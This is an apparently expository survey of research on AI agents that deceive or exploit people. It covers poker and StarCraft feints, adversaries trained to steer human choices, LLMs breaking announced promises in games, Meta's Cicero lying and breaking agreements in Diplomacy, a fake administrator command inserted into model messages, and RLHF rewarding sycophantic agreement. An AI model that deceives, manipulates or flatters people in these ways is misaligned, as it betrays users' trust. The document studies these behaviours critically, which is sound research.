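| Bluff with every worthless hand | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The balanced player earns the same against everyone. An opponent who folds 60% of the time loses more to bluffs but pays less to the unbeatable hands, and the two effects cancel. To profit from an opponent who folds too often, the player has to bluff more often than would be safe against a perfect opponent. But if the opponent notices and starts calling every bet, the player's earnings fall to 1.0.

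Showing that an agent exploits people therefore requires evidence that they regularly make a particular error and that the agent's tactics depend on it. Evidence that the agent misleads them is not enough.

### Pluribus, AlphaStar and a negotiating agent

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of systems that mislead people, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition covers both strategies in the table. One of its examples is Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, which once bluffed the other players into folding by making a large bet without the best cards. The survey mistakenly credits Pluribus with superhuman play in "heads-up" (two-player) poker. Pluribus played six-player poker, and the survey itself describes this game as one against five professionals.

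Pluribus developed its strategy by playing against copies of itself, so its training included no human errors to learn from. Its bluffs are closer to those of a balanced player, who bluffs because predictable betting would reveal their cards. The comparison is loose, because a balanced strategy does not guarantee a fixed result with more than two players. Still, even perfect players would sometimes fold to a bluff, so the professionals' folds are not evidence of a human weakness.

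AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned to send forces to one area as a distraction. Players see only part of the map, so a feint can work even against an opponent who reasons perfectly from what is visible. It is less clear with AlphaStar than with Pluribus whether the program exploits human biases, because AlphaStar imitated human games before it played against versions of itself and may have learned feints that work on people in particular. *AI Deception* reports that this skill helped AlphaStar beat 99.8% of active human players, but that figure reflects AlphaStar's overall play, so we can't tell from it how much the feints contributed.

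*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis and colleagues at Meta, describes a negotiating agent that comes closer to exploitation. Two players had to talk to each other to divide a few books, hats and balls. They valued the items differently, and neither could see the other's values. The researchers first trained the agent on records of human negotiations and then had it practise against a copy of itself, with the value of its share as the reward. According to *AI Deception*, the agent learned a tactic nobody had programmed, which was to feign interest in items it didn't need so that it could later give them up as if making a concession.

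The trick of feigning interest depends on the other side believing the false claim and feeling that a concession deserves something in return. A perfect negotiator would give little weight to a claim that is easy to make and impossible to check. The agent's practice partner was trained on human negotiations, so it may also have tended to accept such claims. The evidence consists of observed cases, and *AI Deception* doesn't report how often the agent feigned interest or how much it gained by doing so. Without those figures, one can't tell whether the behavior was a learned exploit or an occasional habit.

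### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents, which they called adversaries, to steer people towards choices that the researchers had picked in advance.

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide, so the researchers replaced the volunteers with a model. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fitted a recurrent neural network, a network with a memory of earlier steps, to predict each person's next choice. Then they froze this network and trained an adversary against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or won, and received a reward whenever that person behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

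| Task | People used to fit the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for equal choice |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
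| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Earnings were more equal than with a partner that repaid at random |

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if their choice won. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would win. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the task, so it couldn't simply make the target square win more often.

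The agent hid the other square's wins by placing them on turns when people were unlikely to choose it. In simulations, it typically gave the target square several wins in a row at the start. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, it assigned wins to the other one, where they went unseen. If the person strayed, it briefly made the target win more often to bring them back. With a person who tended to alternate, it waited until they tried the other square and got nothing, then put a win there on the next turn, when they were likely to have returned to the target.

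In the 350-trial go/no-go task, people had to press the space bar for a common signal and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could only change the order of the signals and had no information about the person's responses. It placed more of the rare signals towards the end, where people in the earlier data had made more mistakes, but kept them spread out, probably because a cluster would have put people on alert. This ordering led to 2.2 more errors, an increase of about 23%. The analysis included only people with fewer than 32 errors, so the result may not hold for the least attentive participants.

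In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose how much to repay. If the person invested everything and the adversary repaid half, each ended the round with 30 units. If the adversary repaid nothing, it kept all 60 and the person had none.

People usually invested more after a generous repayment. The selfish adversary exploited this by repaying a lot at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments. The researchers trained a second adversary the same way to make the two players' total earnings equal. It also repaid generously early on if investments were low, since it could balance the earnings only if people invested enough.

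### Why this is the clearest evidence of learned exploitation

The adversaries' success depended on regularities in human behaviour. In the first two tasks, the number of wins or signals was fixed, so only their timing could have changed what people did. The adversaries learned about people from the network fitted to recorded choices, without being given a list of biases or a set of tactics.

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested whether the tactics were specific to people. They trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. That adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the model of human choice to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human model got 76.4% against that model and only 55.2% against Q-learners. Both would have lost much less when switched to the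 other opponent if their tactics worked on any learner. This comparison used only simulations.

The same adversary did worse with real people (70%) than with the model of them (76.4%). The researchers suggest the two groups of participants may have differed. Another possible reason is that the adversary learned to exploit some of the model's own errors, as a policy does when it over-optimises a reward model. Dezfouli and colleagues recognise this danger, which arises because an adversary can push the model into situations that its data didn't cover. To limit it, they used very small networks. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the choice task, eight for go/no-go and three for the trust game.

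The experiments don't show that people were foolish. Someone who always chose the target square would have won 25 times, which is also the average for choosing at random, so following the adversary's lead did not necessarily mean winning less. Returning to a square that has won often is also sensible if one has no reason to suspect that somebody is manipulating the wins. In the trust game, a perfectly selfish investor who expected an equally selfish partner would never invest, because the partner would keep everything in the last round and therefore in every round before it. The selfish adversary exploited the same willingness to trust that lets two people earn more together. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the regularities they found as generalisations of traditional cognitive biases, but leave the exact relationship to later research.

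Researchers are still studying how these adversaries influence people. *Attractor Inversion*, which fits four-unit networks to behavioural data, finds that in the two-choice task the adversaries significantly change only how people respond to unrewarded choices. But another version of the paper reports that they change the whole pattern of decisions. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) puts language models in place of the human participants in both the two-choice task and the trust game.

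### When the bias is known in advance

An agent doesn't need to learn a bias from data if its designers can write the bias down. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, use prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risky options. On this account, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The value that a person sees in an option is

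V = Σ v(x) · w(p), with w(p) = p^γ / ( p^γ + (1 − p)^γ )^(1/γ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, p is the probability of each, v(x) is how valuable the outcome feels, and w(p) is the weight that the person gives to its probability.

In one example, Wu and colleagues set v(x) = x^0.88 and γ = 0.6. A person then prefers an action worth 2.3 on average to one worth 2.5, because their perceived values are 2.07 and 1.86 respectively. With the same settings, a 1% chance of 100 dollars has a perceived value of about 3.3, compared with 1 for a certain dollar, although both are worth one dollar on average. An agent that controls where the rewards are can therefore draw people towards options that look better than they are. Wu and colleagues apply the method to allocating police patrols against opportunistic criminals, but they test it only in simulation, so its success depends on how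 well prospect theory describes people's choices.

Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, prove that some biases can be extremely damaging to a player. They consider repeated two-player games like rock-paper-scissors, in which each round ends in a win, a loss or a tie, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The agent sees only its opponent's moves, without knowing the rules or ever learning who won a round. An earlier algorithm could guarantee roughly a tie here, and no agent can guarantee more against a perfect opponent.

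Blum and Dutz show that the agent can win nearly every round if the opponent follows one of several biased rules. These include:

- playing whatever would have beaten the agent's last move;
- playing whatever beats the move the agent has used least, as if that move were overdue (the gambler's fallacy);
- repeating a move after a win and switching after a loss;
- playing whatever would have done best against all the agent's past moves;
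- playing the move that has earned the opponent the highest average payoff so far.

An agent can learn the rules of a game from an opponent who always plays an action that beats the agent's last move. The agent plays each of its n actions once and records the opponent's reply, which beats that action. After n + 1 rounds, the agent knows what the opponent will play next and what beats it, so it wins every round from then on.

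The method against the gambler's fallacy takes longer to set up. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent plays each move once, leaving rock until third. Rock is then the only move it hasn't used, so the opponent plays paper, and the agent learns that paper beats rock. It then plays each move once more, with paper last, and learns that scissors beats paper in the same way. In rounds 7 and 8 it plays paper and scissors, and it never plays rock again. From round 9 onwards the opponent thinks rock is overdue and keeps playing paper, so the agent wins every round with scissors.

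An agent can usually predict its opponent's moves easily, but correct predictions don't guarantee wins. To predict the moves, the agent can list every combination of rules and tie-breaking habits that the opponent might have, take a majority vote, and eliminate the combinations that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, so the agent makes at most 16 mistakes in a three-action game. However, Blum and Dutz construct a six-action game in which an agent with the wrong idea of the rules predicts every move correctly, yet loses two rounds in three and ties the rest. Their methods therefore make the opponent reveal which actions beat which.

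They can also beat some opponents without knowing in advance which biased rule the opponent follows, but they only partially describe which rules are exploitable. The main limitation is that their opponents follow a fixed rule without any randomness. There is some evidence that rock-paper-scissors players roughly follow the third rule, repeating after wins and switching after losses. But real players are inconsistent, and they will probably change strategy after losing twenty rounds in a row.

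### Language models that break promises

Recent studies of language models in games measure whether the models mislead other players when doing so gives them an advantage. No people take part, so the studies don't test whether people are misled.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six classic games with three to five players. Each model was shown its own public announcement of what it would do and the other players' announcements, and then chose an action in private. Across all games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

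To find out whether the models broke promises for gain, the researchers calculated how breaking each promise would affect the model and the group if everyone else kept their word. On average, models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The share of broken promises that were profitable varied widely between models. In the three-player games, it was about 95% for GPT-5, about 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about half for Qwen3-30B. Some of the unprofitable broken promises were probably gambles or miscalculations. For instance, models sometimes caught so many fish from a shared lake that the stock collapsed and nobody earned anything.

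"Promise" is a loose term here, because the experimenters chose the announcements. They also told the models to maximise their payout and attached no penalty to breaking an announcement. In one game, each player has five tokens and may put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A player always earns the most by keeping everything. The experimenters assigned announcements from zero to five tokens equally often, so a player that ignored its announcement and kept everything would break it five times in six, or 83% of the time, which was also GPT-5's rate. In four of the six games, GPT-5's rate matches that of a player that takes the most profitable action regardless of its announcement.

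This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found in the models' explanations. They used GPT-5.1 to judge 20,428 cases of promise-breaking, and most models' explanations usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly optimising their payoff without reflection. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have considered the promise without mentioning it.

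### Choosing a deceptive role

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets models decide whether to deceive. Five players go on a series of missions, and at the start of each one, every player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without the cooperators identifying them. The researchers ran over 1,000 games with 12 models, using the same rules in ten different stories, from a fantasy quest to the allocation of hospital care.

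All the models sometimes chose to defect, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 80%. Claude was the most successful defector and won nearly half of its games in that role, so its low rate didn't reflect a lack of skill. The models that were better at identifying defectors were also better at sabotage.

Defectors rarely relied on outright lies. A GPT-4o judge sorted their successful deceptive statements into four types, and false statements made up at most 9% of any model's total. Most models mainly steered the discussion, while both Gemma models only shifted blame onto other players.

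The choice to defect depended on the game's story as well as the possible gain. Gemma3-27B cooperated every time when the story was about insurance claims but only 12% of the time when it was about policing, although the rules were the same. Olson and colleagues also tested the eight open models with all the rewards multiplied by ten. This doesn't change the better choice for a player who maximises expected points, and most models' behaviour changed little. Some models responded more when the researchers raised only the reward for catching a defector, which suggests that they took the incentives into account.

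## Was Cicero honest with the people it played against?

The language models in these games misled only one another, but Cicero, an agent Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, negotiated with people who didn't know one of the players was a machine. Its messages usually matched the moves it was planning when it sent them, but little in its design stopped it from changing those plans afterwards. Its developers called it largely honest, while critics called it an expert liar.

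In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, and a player who holds 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. When two equally supported units try to enter the same region, neither succeeds, so players usually need help from someone else's units to advance. No agreement is binding. A player who expects support and doesn't get it wastes an attack, and one who leaves a border unguarded because of a truce may lose a supply centre. Betrayal is so much a part of the game that players have a word for it, "stabbing", according to Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal*.

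### How Cicero chooses its moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent with two main parts. A planner predicts what every player will do and chooses Cicero's orders, and a language model writes messages to fit the plan.

In a game like chess, an agent can become very strong just by playing against copies of itself. Diplomacy also requires allies, and an agent that has only played against its own copies may develop habits that people don't understand or won't tolerate. This had already happened to one of the researchers' algorithms, which was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people.

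Cicero's planner therefore balances winning against playing as a person would. It uses an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player i chooses a policy π_i to maximise

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_−i denotes the other players' policies, and u_i is player i's expected result. The anchor policy τ_i, learned from human games, predicts what a person would do in this position after this conversation. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

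This is the RLHF objective with the expected result in place of the reward model's score and λ in place of β. Its solution has the same exponential form, with the probability of an action a proportional to τ_i(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's average value against the other players' predicted policies. piKL predicts that people will play as they usually do when λ is large and do whatever benefits them most when it is small. The planner recalculates every player's policy many times and averages the results.

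Conversation affects the plan through τ_i. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England accepted, the planner estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw its fleet, and Cicero pulled back its own. When England instead sent a hostile reply, the planner put the chance of an attack at about 90%, and Cicero attacked first. Cicero predicts what the sender of a message will do, without trying to decide whether the message is a lie. The prediction takes into account both what people usually do after such a message and what the sender would gain by doing something else.

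The planner also needs to estimate how good each position is. It learned to do this from self-play games without messages, so reinforcement learning never rewarded Cicero for anything it wrote.

### How the plan controls the messages

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from nearly 13 million messages that people sent in 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. A model that only imitated those messages would have no connection to Cicero's plans, so the researchers paired each training message with an *intent*, a set of moves for the sender and the recipient. During play, the planner supplies the intent, and the language model writes a message to go with it.

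The researchers used a second model to infer which moves each message implied, and paired the message with those moves rather than the ones the player went on to make. Otherwise, examples of players who promised support and then attacked would have taught the message-writing model to write promises when it was planning attacks. According to the paper's supplement (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), they trained this second model on a "truthful" subset of the data. To find dishonest turns, they estimated how likely the other player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. Only the second model was trained on this subset, and the model that wrote the messages learned from both honest and dishonest players. *AI Deception* mistakenly describes Cicero itself as trained on the truthful subset.

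In a message about the current turn, the intent contains the move Cicero plans to make and a move for the recipient. Cicero selects the recipient's move from those the recipient might plausibly make, choosing the one that would help Cicero most. Meta AI (2022) described the result as an agent that tells other players its plans and proposes actions that coordinate well with theirs.

Two Diplomacy experts rated messages that the model wrote for 126 game situations. They found 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model wrote without intents. Both experts were co-authors of the paper, but they didn't know which version had written which message. Cicero also used several filters to remove nonsense, insults, messages that contradicted the plan and messages that would hurt its position.

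### Forty games against unsuspecting people

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after eight game years, and players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, where an equal split among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league.

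Meta did not tell the players in these games that they were facing an AI, though the website tells its users that it takes part in AI research. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and that they expected players to treat a known machine differently. In earlier experiments without messages, some people had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. The researchers told all the players about the AI afterwards and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations. Nobody wrote anything during a game to suggest that they had noticed the AI, though one player voiced a suspicion in the chat after a game.

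Cicero's opponents therefore started with a false belief that the researchers deliberately left uncorrected. Any account of Cicero's honesty has to separate that belief from the false beliefs that its own messages caused.

### Where the design leaves room for misleading people

Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. Suppose it tells England that it will support an attack, and a message from Germany then makes a different move look better. The message to England matched the plan when Cicero sent it, but the plan no longer includes that support, and England may not find out until the orders appear. The component that decided when to send messages used the conversation and the board as input but not the plan, so a change of plan did not by itself prompt Cicero to write to England again.

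Cicero's promises about later turns were based even less on a plan, because its planner worked out only the current turn. A model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns. Brown and colleagues say that this saved time, and that choosing the best future moves mattered less because the future was so uncertain. When Cicero promised something for the next turn, it wrote what a human player might have promised in that position, before the planner had considered whether to do it.

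Cicero can also mislead people by leaving things out. A language model that always describes its plan will sometimes warn a neighbour of an attack, so the researchers built a filter to prevent this. Cicero predicts how the recipient would act after reading each of eight possible messages, and how well its own planned move would then turn out. If the best and worst messages differ enough, it discards the lowest three and sends one of the others at random. The researchers set the threshold so that this happens about 15% of the time. The calculation doesn't check whether a message is true or gives an accurate impression. If Cicero is about to attack a region, a message that leads the recipient to leave it undefended will rank highly.

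Another filter removes messages that would make Cicero's planned move seem less likely, such as a friendly message just before an attack. In a test on 1,013 messages written by an early version of Cicero, the filter caught 65% of those that contradicted the plan and removed 24% of the others. Only 20 of the messages contradicted the plan, and the researchers chose the filter's threshold using the same 1,013 messages. If those rates held in the league, just under 1% of the messages that got through would have contradicted the plan, or roughly one of the 130 or so messages Cicero sent per game.

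The last step is the choice of a final move, where Cicero picks the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

The second term favours moves that a person would be likely to make after the same conversation. Suppose the model of human play gives keeping a promise 100 times the probability of breaking it. The promised move then gains a bonus of 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will still break the promise if doing so raises its expected share of the score by more than 1.4 percentage points, about a tenth of an average player's score. Brown and colleagues say the term led Cicero to favour moves consistent with its messages when several moves had similar values.

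Conversation influenced the final move in one other way. The planner evaluated only 35 moves for each player, the ones a person would be most likely to make out of a sample of 60, so it might miss a very surprising betrayal. But Cicero used a smaller λ for its own move than for predicting other players' moves, so it predicted that they would act more closely in line with a conversation than it did itself.

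### The charge against Cicero

Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, and his co-authors doubted that such a successful Diplomacy player could be largely honest. They examined transcripts of Cicero's games and reported in *AI Deception* that it had planned deceptions, broken agreements and told outright lies.

The main example is a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. *AI Deception* argues that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero had agreed to the invasion before it reassured England.

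The transcript shows that Cicero misled England, but it is weaker evidence that the deception came from its planner. The intent behind a message to England contained only Cicero's moves and England's, so it didn't determine what Cicero promised to do if someone else invaded. Bakhtin and colleagues had considered adding other players' moves but found richer intents harder to label and plan with. The language model may have produced the promise by imitating how people talk in such positions, and the filter that ranks messages by their effect on the recipient may also have favoured it. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

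In another case, Cicero, again playing France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. In a third, it was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray it. This reply isn't good evidence of why the planner chose to attack, because Brown and colleagues write that their language model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions.

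The best-known example is unrelated to strategy. Cicero went offline for ten minutes when its infrastructure failed, and when another player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* calls this a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The statement was false, but a simpler explanation is that the language model was imitating people on webDiplomacy, who often chat about their personal lives. The researchers who built Cicero knew that the model invented such details and tried to prevent it by blocking about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". Cicero's planner had no representation of girlfriends or phone calls, so it could not have chosen this excuse for its effect on the other player.

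All of these are selected cases. *AI Deception* says it found numerous examples but doesn't say what share of Cicero's promises they represent. That share matters because the survey's definition of deception requires a systematic pattern. A few striking conversations from more than 5,000 messages can show that Cicero sometimes misled people, but not that it did so more often than a person would have.

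### What Meta and its researchers said

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. According to *AI Deception*, the team also claimed that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

The researchers answered questions on Reddit in December 2022 from the account MetaAI_Official. They said that Cicero didn't always follow through on what it had discussed, because it might change its mind, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player and a co-author of the paper, added that Cicero had only ever "lied" by accident. He said it meant its messages when it sent them and later changed its plan.

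Goff also said that honesty had made Cicero a better player. In VICE's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, he explained that more truthful versions performed better even though they were more likely to reveal an attack to its victim. Players who heard the truth about an attack would later believe a promise not to attack. He also said that Cicero had learned by itself not to volunteer information. The supplement shows that the researchers had built a filter to keep it from revealing its plans, so it didn't learn this entirely by itself.

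The charge received wide coverage in 2024. NY Post's *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans* quotes Park's description of Cicero as a "master of deception". Meta told the newspaper that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy, according to Prophecy Update (2024), a blog that reposted the coverage. In this reply, Meta places the behaviour in the context of a game that allows lying, but doesn't dispute any of the transcripts.

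*AI Deception* and the researchers who built Cicero both accept that Cicero made agreements and then acted against them, but they define honesty differently. The researchers call a message honest if it matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. *AI Deception* also requires Cicero to keep its word afterwards, and nothing in Cicero's design guaranteed that.

### How often Cicero broke its word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) counted broken promises instead of selecting examples. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they were planning. They also marked which messages they sent were lies and which they received seemed to be lies.

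Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It had more seats than the people did, but it would have won only about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

To find broken promises, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into moves. They counted a promise as broken whenever a player said they would make a move, or agreed to make it, and then did not.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
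|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, people broke their word to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke its word to them. The count includes innocent changes of plan, because Wongkamjan and colleagues reason that an unannounced change leaves the other player with a false belief. Cicero's lower rate therefore doesn't come from excusing cases where it had merely changed its mind.

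The difference is less certain than it looks. The detector's precision was 0.51, so about half the broken commitments it reported were not real. Its recall was 0.71, so it missed nearly three in ten. The comparison is fair only if the detector was as accurate on Cicero's messages as on people's. The detector identified only promises about particular moves. In one game, it did not flag that a person playing Italy had agreed to an alliance with Cicero and then deceived it. It would probably miss some of the conduct in Park's examples for the same reason.

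The result also depends on counting by message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, nearly twice as many as people did, and many messages contain no promise. Counted per seat, there were 1.3 detected cases per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people, so by this measure Cicero was about as unreliable as a human player.

People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence about Cicero's honesty, because players were very bad at recognising lies. Recipients spotted only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

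The players in this study also knew that at least one opponent was a machine, which may have made them more suspicious. By the end of a game, they were quite good at telling which players were Cicero, with an F-score of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they identified every Cicero and never mistook a person for Cicero. They also lied to it more often than to each other. About 5% of people's messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other people.

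### Did talking help Cicero win?

Cicero was worse than people at persuading human players to change their moves, which suggests that it didn't win by manipulating them. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they hadn't planned before the conversation. Cicero and the people both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Cicero succeeded with people 10.9% of the time, while people succeeded with each other 21.1% of the time. The detector was more reliable for persuasion, with a precision of 0.81.

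This lower success rate may partly reflect players' distrust of an opponent they knew was a machine, so Cicero could have been more persuasive in Meta's league. Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, thought the weakness lay in Cicero itself. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he says that Cicero is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and knows what moves to make, but that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

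The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. They used ordinary language in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the rest. The best form of communication added 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

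Meaningful messages therefore made little difference to Cicero's results, at least against copies of itself. These copies took up each other's suggestions only 7% of the time, so messages might matter more against people, who are easier to persuade. But the result shows that Cicero can play well without gaining much from conversation, so deception is unlikely to explain most of its success.

### Biased opponents or trusting ones?

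Cicero's design had the components needed to exploit people, since it modelled how they respond to messages and rejected messages that would lead to unfavourable responses. But while Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries against a model of human choice, Cicero only used its model to discard three messages out of eight, and only on some occasions. The main evidence for this filter is that, 62% of the time, experts preferred the messages it kept to the ones it rejected. This doesn't show how much the filter added to Cicero's score, or whether it worked by misleading anyone.

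There is also no evidence that the people Cicero misled were making a systematic error. Nobody can do well in Diplomacy without relying on others, and even human players were rarely detected breaking commitments to each other. Believing a specific promise of support is often a player's best choice, even though players will sometimes lose by doing so. Cicero benefited from trust that was predictable and mostly reasonable. In Meta's league, it also benefited from the trust people give to someone they believe is human.

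The transcripts are better evidence of what Cicero's objective left out. Its planner maximised an expected share of the score, with a penalty for departing from human play. Neither part rewarded telling the truth or keeping a promise, and the model of human play was learned from people who sometimes broke their promises. Honesty came in only through a requirement that messages fit the current plan, and almost nothing required Cicero to stick to earlier messages when it made a new plan.

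"Learned to deceive" is a misleading description of Cicero, because training never rewarded a message for deceiving anyone. The language model learned by imitation, and the reinforcement learning used no messages. According to Courthouse News, Park told reporters that deception generally arises because it turns out to be the best way to do well at the training task, but that explanation doesn't fit Cicero. Through self-play, Cicero learned how much it could gain by taking a poorly defended region. It would take one even after promising not to, much as a cleaning robot neglects a room that its reward doesn't cover.

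If Meta wanted an agent that played well and that its partners could rely on, the expected score was a flawed proxy, and checking each message against the current plan could not fix it. To keep promises reliably, an agent would need a planner that penalizes breaking them. Bakhtin and colleagues note a related gap, which is that Cicero didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game.

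### Newer language models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed a specially trained language model and planner, but by 2025 researchers were testing general-purpose language models on Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning, found that OpenAI's o1 ended up with fewer supply centres when players could negotiate than when they couldn't. The paper suggests that intense social interaction disrupted o1's planning. More than 98% of the models' messages agreed with their stated objectives, but this measure doesn't show whether the models kept their promises, because it doesn't compare their messages with their moves.

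*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best, and o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its forces grew.

These good relations may have hurt o3's results. The researchers suspected that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, so they repeated the games without messages. On a score that combines survival, supply centres and early victory, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance, to 3.1. This fits their explanation, but o3 may also have planned better when negotiating didn't distract it, as *SPIN-Bench* suggests for o1.

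Duffy and colleagues also tested which kinds of persuasion work. They set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships using a particular method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to empathy and fairness. Inserting a fake administrator's command into the message succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest persuasion, but improved relations more than twice as much. All the recipients were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so the experiment reveals weaknesses of that model and not of people. A person would be unlikely to obey the fake command.

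*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages and examines how those tactics relate to success. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with the personality of a different state, play one another in a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China.

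## How do the biases of human raters get into an agent's behaviour?

Unlike Cicero's training, RLHF rewards a chatbot for what it writes, so the raters' biases can shape its answers. Even unbiased raters can reward the wrong behaviour if they see too little of the agent's work to judge it.

### A bias term in the comparison formula

To include a bias in the Bradley-Terry formula, write people's choices in terms of quality, q, and a feature, s, that raters overvalue:

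P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( q_A − q_B + b·(s_A − s_B) ).

Here b is how much the feature is worth to raters, in the same units as quality. If b = 0, they choose on quality alone, apart from random error.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and asks a chatbot about it. Answer A wrongly agrees with the user and has a quality of 0.4. Answer B corrects the user and has a quality of 1.0. Let s be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, and let agreement be worth b = 1. Then

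P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(0.4 − 1.0 + 1) = sigmoid(0.4) ≈ 0.60.

The wrong answer wins about 60% of comparisons, whereas unbiased raters would choose it only 35% of the time.

The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, and the score that fits them best is q + b·s. Under this score, the wrong answer gets 1.4 and the correct one gets 1.0. More data of the same kind doesn't correct the error. After 100 comparisons of these two answers, the estimated lead of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so a designer might still doubt which answer is better. After 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about 0.04, and the designer would have less reason to doubt the incorrect ranking.

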